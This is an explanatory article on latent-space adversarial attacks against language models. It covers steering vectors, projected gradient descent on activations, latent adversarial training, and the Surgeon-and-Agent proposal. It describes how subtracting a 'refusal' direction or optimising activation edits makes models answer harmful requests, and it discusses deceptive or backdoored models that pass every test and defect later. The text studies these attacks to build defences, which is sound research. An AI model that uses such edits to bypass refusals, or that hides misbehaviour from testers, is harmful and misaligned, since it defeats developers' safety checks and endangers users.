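# Latent-Space Adversarial Search: Finding Model Failures That No Written Prompt Triggers

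## What does it mean to attack a model's hidden activations instead of its prompt?

Latent-space adversarial search tests a neural network by changing its hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Most testing of large language models relies on prompts: a tester writes one, reads the answer and writes another. In a latent-space search, the tester leaves the prompt alone and alters the activations until the model does something its developers wanted to prevent. Researchers use the method to look for failures that written prompts have not brought out, and some also train models to resist it. They disagree about how much such a failure reveals about a model whose users can only type prompts.

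### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers that adjust a set of vectors (lists of numbers) step by step. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *VASAE* (2026), a paper on labelling the contents of activations. Other models differ more in size than in design. GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and the longest vectors among the 18 models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) have 8,192 numbers.

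When a model is given the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the tokenizer splits it into tokens, ten if each word and the colon count as one. For each token, the model looks up a row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The sentence therefore enters the first layer as ten vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and the model works only with vectors from there until the output.

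Every layer adds something to these vectors. For a single token position, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an update that in plain notation reads

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector at that position after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position by itself. Because each layer adds its result to what was there before, the vector after layer 20 is the original embedding plus everything that twenty layers have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, since later layers can use whatever earlier layers have left in it. The picture has become common enough that *A Primer on the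 Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) builds its whole account on it. A hidden activation, or latent state, is the vector at a given layer and position, and the residual stream is the usual place to tamper with one.

The next word depends on the vector at the last position. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at "is" is the only one that can draw on the entire sentence, a point that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses to decide where to look for hidden behaviour. After layer 32 the model rescales that vector (the step LN, for layer normalisation), multiplies it by a second matrix W to get one score per vocabulary entry, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

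p(next token) = softmax(W · LN(h(32)))

The program picks a token, attaches it to the text and runs again.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave this sentence to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed it with "Austin". Getting from Dallas to Austin should involve Texas, and they found components in the middle of the computation that represented it. They suppressed those components and switched on the ones for California, which they had identified by running the sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The model then produced "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas".

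The explanation warrants some caution because their tools gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to show this success. But they made the swap in the real model, so the changed answer does not depend on how anyone interprets the components.

We can make the model output "Sacramento" either by typing "Oakland" or by leaving the text unchanged and editing the activations the model computes from it. A latent-space attack is an edit of the second kind, meant to produce a harmful output.

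### Where an adversary can act

The most familiar place to attack a model is its text input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack that aims to get around the restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusal to help with a crime. But text is awkward to search because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. An attacker can only replace "Dallas" with another token or leave it. In images, the focus of much early work on adversarial attacks, an attacker can shift every pixel by an invisible amount, using the gradient, which shows which small changes do the most damage.

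An adversary can go one step further in and attack the embeddings. This means skipping the look-up table and passing vectors directly to the first layer, whether or not they match any row in the table. The attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts all the chosen embedding vectors at once. It sets no limit on how far they may move, because the goal is to find the worst output a model can produce. The adversary can again use the gradient in this setting, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) rated such attacks considerably more powerful, at least for the time being, than attacks on discrete text.

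The adversary can instead alter the residual stream partway through the model, such as after layer 5 or layer 20. In the ten-token example, that gives the adversary 40,960 numbers to change at a single layer. The best-known edit of this kind, the steering vector, is much simpler. It is one fixed direction, typically the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on a contrasting set, and the experimenter adds or subtracts it at every token position, whatever the text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, subtracted a "refusal" direction in three small models, which then answered harmful requests that they otherwise declined. An adversarial perturbation in the stricter sense comes from an optimisation that searches for the most damaging change, often for one particular input.

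A compact notation, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, use, covers all of these cases. Cut the network in two at some layer. The first part, f, maps the text x to hidden activations, and the second part, g, maps hidden activations to the output. The whole model is then g(f(x)). An adversary who attacks the input and one who attacks the activations get, respectively,

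g(f(x + δ)) and g(f(x) + δ)

where δ is the change and a perturbation budget, ε, caps its size: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In the left-hand expression whatever the adversary does must still pass through f. In the right-hand one f has already finished.

For language, the left-hand expression is only figurative, since a small number can't be added to a word. The adversary instead replaces x with another text x′. The network can be cut at any point. If the cut comes directly after the look-up table, the right-hand expression describes an embedding-space attack, so Casper and colleagues can call word embeddings the first latent state in the network.

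An activation attacker with a large enough budget can reproduce the effect of replacing x with any prompt x′ that has the same number of tokens. The attacker sets δ = f(x′) − f(x), and g receives exactly what it would have received from x′. The reverse does not hold, because most choices of δ give a vector that f does not produce for any text. Searching over δ is therefore a relaxed version of searching over prompts, which makes the problem easier but allows some solutions that no prompt can produce.

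Adversarial training can use either type of attack. Developers attack the model, train it to give the right answer under that attack, and repeat. When the attack adds δ to f(x), this is called latent adversarial training.

### Who has the access

A person who uses a chatbot through a website or a programming interface controls only x. NIST calls an attack from this position black-box, meaning that the attacker can submit queries and read the results but has little or no knowledge of the system behind them. Such a user cannot easily reuse an embedding attack found on another model, because a hosted model usually accepts only natural language. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* notes that different models also have different embedding spaces, so a perturbation found on one does not transfer directly to another.

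The developer can read and change everything. For most purposes, anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model such as Llama can too, including adding any δ at any layer and retraining the model. NIST defines a white-box attack more strictly than common usage does, requiring full knowledge of the system, including the training data. Under that definition, a downloader who has the parameters but not the data would count as "gray-box". Researchers who work on activations mostly ignore this distinction and use "white-box" for anyone who holds the weights and can intervene on what the model computes. The looser definition is the relevant one for activation attacks because they need no training data.

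Papers with very similar mathematics can address different threats. *Soft Prompt Threats* is about open-weight models, where an attacker can carry out the attack as described. Casper and colleagues perturb activations as a stand-in for problems that developers cannot list in advance, such as a jailbreak invented next year. They state that their threat is not an attacker with access to the latent space. They want the model to withstand the unforeseen problems, whether or not it also withstands the perturbations.

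### Three things "no prompt triggers it" can mean

Finding a failure in a model's activations that ordinary testing missed does not prove that no prompt triggers it. The phrase "no prompt triggers it" can refer to three claims of very different strength.

Saying that no written prompt triggers a failure may be a claim about people, namely that no human would write the prompt that does. Casper and colleagues list known forms of jailbreak, including encoded messages, unintelligible strings and pictures made of typed characters. NIST describes a chatbot that censored a forbidden term in plain English but gave the harmful information when the term was drawn in typed characters. Hardly anyone would type such a drawing in ordinary use, but an attacker would, and it is still a prompt.

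Saying that no written prompt triggers a failure may mean only that no search has found one. With a vocabulary of 128,256 there are roughly 10⁵¹ possible prompts of exactly ten tokens, so any search covers a tiny fraction of them. Backdoors (also called trojans) show how little a failed search can prove. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. NIST points out that the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. A tester who does not know the trigger might try prompts for years without finding it, even though a working prompt exists and the person who planted the backdoor knows it.

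Or it may mean that no prompt exists. This is a claim about every possible text, so in practice it takes a proof, however many searches have failed. Mishra and colleagues offer one for steered activations, and they concede that their own prompt searches could not have settled the question.

Even this strongest claim is ambiguous unless we say whether the prompt is supposed to produce the hidden state or only the behaviour. Proving that no prompt produces a given hidden state doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same behaviour. In the Dallas experiment, probably no sentence leaves the model in exactly the edited state, with "Dallas" in the text and California components at the strengths the experimenters set, but many prompts lead the model to answer "Sacramento".

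### Unreachable and off-manifold

A hidden state h is reachable if some text x produces it when the model runs unaltered, meaning f(x) = h. A model accepts texts only up to a certain length, so there are finitely many possible prompts and therefore finitely many reachable states. If we treat the coordinates of activations as real numbers, the space of activations is continuous, so nearly every point in it is unreachable.

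"Off-manifold" is a looser term. A manifold is, roughly, a curved surface inside a larger space. Ordinary inputs are thought to produce states on or near such a surface, leaving most of the space empty. A state is off-manifold if it is far enough from that surface. The boundary is a matter of degree because it depends on which inputs researchers treat as ordinary and what distance they count as far enough.

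Unreachable and off-manifold states are easy to confuse. If we drew a dot on a sheet of paper for every possible prompt, placed where its hidden state falls, most of the dots would crowd into a narrow, curved band. A point between two neighbouring dots in the band is unreachable because no prompt lands exactly there, but it is very close to a real prompt's state, and g may well give almost the same output for both. The outputs could still differ, since language models can be very sensitive to changes in their activations, according to a 2023 result by Fort that Casper and colleagues cite. A point in an empty corner of the page is also unreachable, but it has no dots near it, so it is off-manifold too. A page of gibberish might produce a lone dot in that corner, and that state would be reachable but off-manifold.

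The literature does not always distinguish off-manifold states from unreachable ones. Mishra and colleagues write that steering moves activations "off the manifold", but they use "manifold" to mean the states that prompts can produce. They set out to prove that steered states are unreachable, and they leave to future work how close those states might come to reachable ones. Casper and colleagues accept in a footnote that real inputs cannot induce every latent state, but they are more concerned with how far perturbed states lie from ordinary ones. They clip each perturbed activation to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch, so that the attack is less likely to enter an irrelevant part of the space. Clipping roughly guards against off-manifold states, but it does not make a state reachable.

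Security researchers faced a version of this problem before language models made it prominent. NIST describes work on malware detectors, which classify a program using a list of measured features. An attacker may find a feature list that fools the detector but be unable to build a working Android app with those features, because many lists correspond to no feasible program.

Casper and colleagues see an advantage in letting the search enter unreachable states, because it could expose weaknesses that the developers' prompts have missed but that someone else's input might later trigger. Mishra and colleagues hold that when steering makes a model misbehave, this is not evidence that any prompt could make it misbehave in the same way.

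## Why look for failures inside the network when one could write more prompts?

A prompt that makes a model misbehave is good evidence because anyone with access to the model can type it again. An edited activation lacks that advantage, so people who search activations need a reason to think writing more prompts would not be enough. Casper and colleagues acknowledge three earlier blog posts on the idea: Paul Christiano's *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) and Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022). All three concern a model that passes every test and later fails on an input the testers could not construct.

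### How much more testing can rule out

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) tried to make a classifier highly reliable by searching for inputs on which it failed. The classifier screened a language model's continuations of a text and was supposed to reject any in which someone got hurt. People used a software tool to find failures, which the researchers then used to train the classifier. Casper and colleagues point out that the trained classifiers remained somewhat vulnerable, even to the attack method that had supplied the training examples.

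Would more tests have solved the problem? Hubinger considers an easy case, in which a model misbehaves at random with some fixed but unknown probability, and the tests are drawn from exactly the same kind of inputs as real use. Suppose we begin by treating every value of that probability as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses works out to

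m / (n + m + 1)

With a million clean tests, the chance is about 1% over 10,000 uses and about 50% over a million uses. Hubinger notes that the starting assumption is pessimistic, since we might hope that random misbehaviour is rare to begin with. Still, the formula is reassuring only when a model's tests far outnumber its future uses, and any popular chatbot will be used far more often than it was tested.

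Even this calculation assumes that tests look like real use. In Christiano's example of how that assumption can fail, a model behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, in which case it does something terrible. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes, which served as a public challenge to codebreakers. Nobody had published its factors when Hubinger wrote. The model can check proposed factors with one multiplication, but even a tester who understands the model perfectly can't write the prompt that triggers the failure, because that would require factoring the number. If somebody publishes the factors, the model will eventually come across them and fail.

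Christiano admitted that the example was silly, but it belongs to a large family of conditions that Hubinger describes as easier to check than to produce. In a much more ordinary case, a model trained on web text could treat any date later than its training data as a sign that training is over. At the other extreme, the condition could be a text whose cryptographic hash, a sort of numerical fingerprint, is all zeros. The tester might not even be able to prove that such a text exists.

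A model might have such a condition because it is deceptive, which is Hubinger's main worry. He means that the model behaves well in training to keep training from changing its goals, then behaves differently once it is in use. A person could also plant the condition on purpose, as a backdoor. The RSA example shows that a search over inputs couldn't rule out either possibility, but it doesn't make either one more likely.

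### Describing an input without writing it

Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input instead of writing one. The adversary can't write an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048, but it can write the phrase "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is called a pseudo-input. Hubinger treats it as a predicate α, where α(x) means that the description fits the input x. An overseer then has to judge how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, without having one to try. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is roughly a person who can consult the model or an earlier copy of it.

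The adversary looks for "unacceptable" behaviour, a term with a technical meaning here. Christiano sets two conditions for a standard of acceptability. We should be satisfied with a model that always meets the standard and also performs well on average, and requiring a model to always meet it shouldn't make training much harder. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything interesting is acceptable, but deceiving the developers might not be. The standard has to be this lenient because nobody can train a model that never makes mistakes, whereas training one that never deceives anyone might be feasible.

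Pseudo-inputs have to meet two conditions of their own. It must be feasible for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if there are any on which it behaves unacceptably, the adversary must be able to find one without much trouble. Christiano therefore disallowed descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone". No model could pass that test, since the description already assumes the bad behaviour. Hubinger thought a ban like this would be awkward to enforce and weighted each description by its probability instead:

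P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α(x)) · P(unacceptable given α(x))

Here x is an input drawn from deployment. The adversary looks for the description with the largest product, meaning a situation that is reasonably likely to come up and in which the model is reasonably likely to misbehave. The murderous description no longer causes a problem, because it is weighted by how likely the overseer thinks such inputs are.

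To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a model will receive a million inputs in deployment and behave unacceptably on 100 of them, so the true failure rate is 0.0001. Of those failures, 90 happen on inputs that contain the factors.

| Description α | Inputs it fits | Failures among them | P(α(x)) | P(unacceptable given α(x)) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 100 | 90 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
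| Contains a number of over 300 digits | 10,000 | 95 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.000095 |
| Any input at all | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The product is the share of all inputs that both fit the description and lead to a failure, so it cannot exceed the true failure rate. It is lower than the true rate whenever some inputs that cause failures don't fit the description.

In a footnote, Hubinger claimed that the approximation is exact only if some description fits the unacceptable inputs and no others. A commenter pointed out that this is too strict. The description "any input at all" also fits many harmless inputs, yet its product in the table equals the true rate. The approximation is exact if the description with the largest product covers every unacceptable input, however many acceptable ones it also covers.

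I think the correction matters for more than the footnote's sake, and the reason is visible in the table.

 

The widest description always has the largest product, but it doesn't help an overseer, who would have to estimate a failure rate of one in ten thousand across everything the model might ever see. Under the narrow description the failure rate is 90%, which is much harder to miss. Hubinger recognises that the difficulty remains, because an adversary allowed to propose "an input on which the model is unacceptable" leaves all of the work to whoever estimates the probabilities. He still sees reason to have an adversary, since developers can restrict it to descriptions an overseer can check, and it can learn from its successes and failures.

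The overseer can't get the 90% figure by running the model on an example, so the overseer has to look inside the model and work out what it would do. Hubinger concludes that the proposal mostly depends on transparency, meaning tools for understanding what a model computes, and that the overseer would need more information about the model than the model has about itself. He offers the scheme largely to find out which tools would be necessary.

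### The Surgeon and the Agent

Christiano had also suggested letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation. Jermyn turned this into a procedure for training a model, called the Agent, against an adversary, called the Surgeon. After the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon, which has access to the input, activations and output, looks for a change to the activations that makes the Agent do badly on its training objective. The developers then hold that change fixed while they update the Agent to do better despite it, and the cycle repeats.

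The Surgeon could find its changes by following the gradient, or it could try random ones and keep those that do the most damage. Jermyn would prefer it to be a simple program, like the "fuzzers" that testers use to feed large amounts of malformed data to software. A Surgeon that was itself a large neural network might have goals of its own and train the Agent to share them.

In the RSA example, the Surgeon doesn't need the factors. If the Agent behaves differently when its input contains them, something in its activations must also change, and the Surgeon only has to find that change and make it directly. Jermyn compares the result to an intrusive thought, because the Agent's input is harmless but its activations are those of a model thinking about something terrible. Training should teach the Agent not to act on that thought.

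Jermyn calls his method a form of relaxed adversarial training, and an edited state does resemble a pseudo-input, since it represents a situation that nobody has to write out. Hubinger's overseer has to predict how the model would behave in that situation, whereas Jermyn's method can run the rest of the network to find out. But the Surgeon has no substitute for P(α(x)), the probability that the situation comes up. If no input produces the edited state, that probability is zero, so Hubinger's formula would give the failure no weight, while Jermyn's procedure would still penalise the Agent for it.

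### Why hidden layers might be easier to search

Searching inside the network is easier than writing prompts only if the network has something like a switch for the failure. Casper and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this. The space of possible inputs is vast compared with the set of features that matter for a task, and a network's layers gradually represent an input in a more compressed, abstract and structured way. Thousands of differently worded requests for the same dangerous information might have quite similar representations by the middle of the network, so an adversary working there could search over something closer to the idea of the request than to its wording. They hypothesize that failures that are hard to bring out through inputs may be comparatively easy to bring out through activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025)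 repeats this reasoning and claims only that the method can "potentially activate hidden failure modes".

Casper and colleagues chose to attack fairly early layers in their transformers, the third of 24 in one and the fourth of 32 in another, although deep layers would be the best place to attack if only abstraction mattered. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because they picked the layers that gave the best models after training and did not measure where failures were easiest to find. Attacking late also leaves fewer layers that could learn to resist the change. A commenter on Jermyn's post thought that choosing the right change to a model's inner state would be no easier than finding a bad input.

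### What follows from a latent failure, and from its absence

Whether or not the search is easier, ruling out failures inside the network can also rule out failures on prompts that nobody has written. In the notation of the previous section, f turns an input into activations and g turns activations into an output. If g behaves acceptably on every state the adversary can reach, f(x) + δ for every permitted δ, then the model behaves acceptably on every input x′ whose activations f(x′) are among those states. This holds even if the developers could not write x′ themselves, for example because it contains the factors of RSA-2048. This is why Casper and colleagues, who call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, think that latent training might support stronger assurances in high-stakes uses.

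The assurance is hard to obtain in full. It requires good behaviour on every state in the set, but a search that finds no failure covers only some of them, as with prompt testing. The developers also can't check that f(x′) lies inside the set if they don't have x′. Training that changes the early layers changes f too, so any guarantee has to be established for the finished model.

The reverse inference fails altogether, because a bad state in the set may be one that no input leads to. Suppose two models each behave badly only when a single activation goes above 8. Ordinary inputs leave it at 0 in both. In the first model, the factors of RSA-2048 raise it to 10. In the second, no input can raise it above 3. An adversary who starts from ordinary inputs can't tell these models apart by adding up to 5 to the activation, or by adding up to 9. With a limit of 5, the adversary finds no failure in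 either model and so misses a real one. With a limit of 9, the adversary finds a failure in both, although only the first model can fail on an actual input.

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) examined image classifiers that had been trained to withstand small changes to their input images. The classifiers resisted those changes, but small changes to their hidden layers still badly impaired their performance. Training them further to withstand latent changes also improved their accuracy on attacked images. At least some of the latent weakness was therefore connected to failures that an image could cause, although a latent failure did not prove that such an image existed.

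### How much freedom to give the Surgeon

Jermyn himself raises the most serious objection to the method, which is that a Surgeon without limits can always make the model fail. If the goal is a language model that never outputs the word "kill", the Surgeon can push the final layer's activations straight towards that word. No training could prevent this, and the failure would reveal nothing about the model. Christiano had anticipated this problem. He wanted an adversary that could produce any failure that might arise naturally, but he saw that one with too much power could trivially cause a catastrophe.

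Jermyn suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, limiting the share of activations it can alter in any layer (to 10%, for example), and capping the size of each change. He expects researchers to find suitable limits by experimenting on small models, because it is easy to tell when limits are too loose: the Agent keeps failing and never improves. They could also start with tight limits and relax them as the Agent gets better at coping. He expects a Surgeon with enough freedom to beat even a very safe model, but hopes training can produce Agents that handle quite strong Surgeons.

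Limits on the size of the Surgeon's changes can also hide the failure it is supposed to find. One commenter pointed out that a model might record having seen the factors of RSA-2048 in a single activation, which is normally tiny but becomes very large once the factors appear. A Surgeon restricted to small changes couldn't make that change directly. It would need to find many small changes in earlier layers that add up to a large one, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter proposed replacing the cap with an overall budget that would allow either a few large changes or many small ones. Jermyn agreed that this was a good point. An overall budget fixes this case, but developers would still have to guess how large a change the unknown trigger would make.

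Another commenter asked whether the training might teach the Agent to scramble its internal workings so that the Surgeon could no longer find anything to change, leaving the bad behaviour in place but harder to detect. Jermyn conceded that the training pushes towards internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that the Agent would learn real robustness more easily than concealment. He also thought the method would come too late for a model that was already robustly deceptive, so developers would have to use it from the start of training, while a deceptive model's switch was still crude enough to find. This assumes that deception develops gradually. Jermyn acknowledged the assumption when a reader questioned it, and added that a model assembled from pre-trained parts might turn deceptive more suddenly than one trained whole from scratch.

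## How does an adversary search activation space?

Researchers who have built adversaries like Jermyn's Surgeon for language models mostly search with the gradient. The search is then an optimisation problem in which the adversary adjusts δ to raise or lower a single number, the loss.

### Choosing what to optimise

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to some chosen answer, so an unlikely answer has a high loss. Suppose the prompt x asks for help with a crime, the good answer y is a refusal, and the bad answer ỹ provides the help. The adversary can use either answer:

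untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

targeted: choose δ to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which need only an example of good behaviour, such as refusing to help with a crime. This suits their aim of guarding against failures nobody has named. But the attack only makes the refusal less likely and doesn't determine what the model does instead. If the refusal's probability falls from 90% to 1%, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 4.6, whether the model now helps with the crime or produces gibberish.

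Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, switched to targeted attacks. For jailbreaks, they collected prompts, each paired with a harmless and a harmful answer. This gives the attack a specific definition of success, but someone has to define the failure beforehand.

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) take a single prompt and search for a vector that, when added at an early layer, changes the activations in a later layer as much as possible. Some of the vectors they found overrode safety training or brought out backdoors. The search maximizes the change in activations rather than harm, so a person has to read the outputs to learn what each vector does.

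### Projected gradient descent

Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both search with projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Run the first part of the model on the prompt to get f(x), and set δ to zero or to a small random change.
2. Add δ to f(x), run the rest of the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the effect of a slight change to each number in δ. The model's weights stay fixed.
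4. Move δ a short distance along the gradient to raise the loss, or against it to lower the loss.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection.

The adversary repeats steps 2 to 5 until the attack works or the allotted steps run out.

Suppose a model has only two activations and refuses a request whenever its score, 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second, is above 5. The weights w = (3, 4) are called the readout. For the state h = (2, 1), the score is 10, which is 5 above the threshold, so the model refuses.

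Moving directly against w lowers the score fastest. The length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit of movement in that direction lowers the score by 5, and the smallest edit that removes the excess has length 5/5 = 1. That edit, δ = (−0.6, −0.8), moves the state to (1.4, 0.2), where the score is exactly 5 and the model no longer refuses.

Projected gradient descent finds the same edit. The gradient of the score is (3, 4) everywhere. Each step subtracts one tenth of the gradient from δ, so the first step moves δ from zero to (−0.3, −0.4) and lowers the score to 7.5. The second step gives (−0.6, −0.8) and a score of 5. A third would give (−0.9, −1.2), whose length of 1.5 exceeds the budget of 1, so the projection returns δ to (−0.6, −0.8).

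Other directions are less efficient. Changing only the first activation takes an edit of length 1.67, and moving at right angles to w, along (4, −3), never changes the score. With two activations, a random direction is often good enough, but in 4,096 dimensions a typical random direction has only about 1/√4,096, or 1/64, of its length along w. Even a random edit that moves the score in the intended direction would typically have to be about 64 times as long as the best one.

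The example leaves out most of what makes the search hard. In a real network the gradient changes as δ moves, so the search can stop at an edit that no small adjustment improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. The example also has only one direction that matters and one score to change, whereas an attack on a chatbot has to alter a whole answer.

### Where to search, and how far

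The choice of layer affects what an adversary can find. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by editing several layers at once, with a separate limit on the size of the edits to each, and they used four evenly spaced layers. They edit only the prompt positions because the adversary optimises towards a harmful answer while the model trains on a harmless one, and the two share only the prompt. The attack in *Soft Prompt Threats* leaves the instruction's vectors unchanged and optimises extra vectors next to them, because editing the instruction risked overfitting and poorer text.

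A δ fitted to one prompt may exploit something peculiar to that prompt. To find a universal vector, the adversary minimises the average loss over many prompts:

minimise over δ: (1/N) · Σ L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), ỹᵢ)

Sheshadri and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that universal attacks might be easier to interpret and might better target the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour.

Casper and colleagues found the size of the budget ε hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, and both groups tried a range of values.

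A limit on the length of the perturbation δ treats every direction alike, although activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Clipping each activation to its observed range helps but ignores how activations vary together. If two activations always rise and fall together between 0 and 3, clipping still permits the state (3, 0), which ordinary inputs never produce. Whitening accounts for these correlations by rescaling the space so that one unit is one standard deviation in every direction. The adversary limits δ in the rescaled space and then converts it back. If the two activations have a standard deviation of 2 along their shared direction and 0.1 across it, a limit of 1 in the rescaled space allows a change of 2 along that direction but only 0.1 across it.

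Sheshadri and colleagues tried whitening when they trained a model to forget the Harry Potter books. Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that accounted for differences between neurons and saw no clear change from using the ordinary distance.

Both remedies can exclude the failure that the adversary is looking for. In the earlier example, a model records the factors of RSA-2048 in one activation, which ordinary prompts never raise. A range set separately for each activation would therefore rule out raising it, and whitening would heavily penalize raising it. Casper and colleagues take their minimum and maximum across all neurons in a batch. If that means one shared range, the adversary could raise the activation, but the range would also exclude fewer unnatural states.

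### Fort's scaling experiments

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate by editing activations. He tested eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, small by 2023 standards. For each attack, he drew random tokens for both a context and a target string. He then searched for an edit to the vectors just after the embedding layer that made the model continue with exactly that string when the most likely token was selected at each step. He set no limit on the size of the edit.

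Attacks went from almost always succeeding to almost never succeeding as the target got longer, so Fort recorded the target length at which half of them succeeded. That length grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose vectors he edited.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens controlled per edited token | Numbers edited per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
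| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28 |

Fort calls the ratio in the last column surprisingly constant. That description fits the five Pythia models, which differ 40-fold in size, but Phi-1 needs three times as many numbers per output token as Pythia-1.4B, even though their vectors are the same length.

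The amount of control also depended on how much of each vector the attacker could edit and how many contexts the edit had to work on. Editing a quarter of each vector gave about a quarter of the control, and an edit that had to work on n contexts at once controlled about 1/n as many tokens in each.

To compare this with attacks on text, Fort replaced the tokens in Pythia-70M's context one position at a time, trying the entire vocabulary at each position and keeping the best token. He had to replace about eight tokens to force one output token, but could do the same by editing 1/24 of a single token's activations, which makes editing activations about 200 times as powerful per token.

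Fort attributes most of this gap to the amount of information the attacker controls. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 gives the attacker roughly 16 bits of control, whereas setting 512 numbers of 16 bits each gives 8,192. Per bit, replacing tokens was 2.6 times as effective as changing activations, which he thinks makes sense because the model was trained to receive tokens. The comparison is rough. Choosing tokens one at a time can miss better combinations, which makes text attacks look weaker than they are. Fort also suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each number, which would make activation attacks look less efficient than they are.

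Some of the attacks have no equivalent in text of the same length. A single-token context can be any of only about 50,000 tokens, so it can produce at most about 50,000 continuations. By editing the activations of one token in Pythia-1.4B, Fort could make the model output about half of random 128-token strings, nearly all of which no single token could produce. A longer prompt might still produce some of them, for instance one containing the string and an instruction to repeat it.

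These experiments measure control when edits can be any size, so they don't show that a small edit would be enough. Fort left size-limited attacks to later work. Because the experiments use random strings, they also don't show how easily an edit could make a model trained to refuse give a harmful answer.

### Random directions and optimised ones

An optimised vector is interesting only if it does something that a random vector of the same length does not. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors at every position while models answered harmful requests. The models always refused without the vectors but complied between 1% and 13% of the time with them, depending on the model and the prompt. The effect was strongest in early or middle layers and dropped sharply in late ones. In one model, compliance rose as the vectors got longer, then fell because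 the output stopped making sense.

Those vectors were long, from a quarter to twice the average length of the activations. Small changes behave differently, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated the activation vector at one position in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the second-to-last layer changed. Small rotations had almost no effect (a "plateau"), but larger ones did. On one measure, the most sensitive directions were about 70 times as responsive as the least sensitive.

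They also tested whether models respond differently to meaningful directions than to other directions. They built directions for concepts such as gender and wealth from contrasting prompts, then compared single directions with mixtures of two. If only the size of an edit mattered, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions would need the same push as either one alone. Their fitted curves imply that the mixture needs a push about 6% longer. This small effect held in all six models they tested, while random directions showed almost no effect. For directions found by Mack and Turner's method, the figure is about 3%, with a margin of error that extends almost to zero.

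Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the network may be correcting errors, suppressing noise while staying responsive to the features it uses. They accept that the plateau could have another cause, such as a mechanism that returns small off-manifold changes to the region of ordinary activations. Either way, an adversary limited to small edits may find no failures only because later layers suppress those edits.

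The comparison with random vectors also depends on how researchers draw them. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so random vectors that favor no direction are an unfair baseline. It proposes drawing random vectors that match the spread of real activations. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compared both kinds of random vector with differences between pairs of real activations. From layer 3 of GPT-2 onwards, the loss was significantly more sensitive to the real differences than to either kind of random vector.

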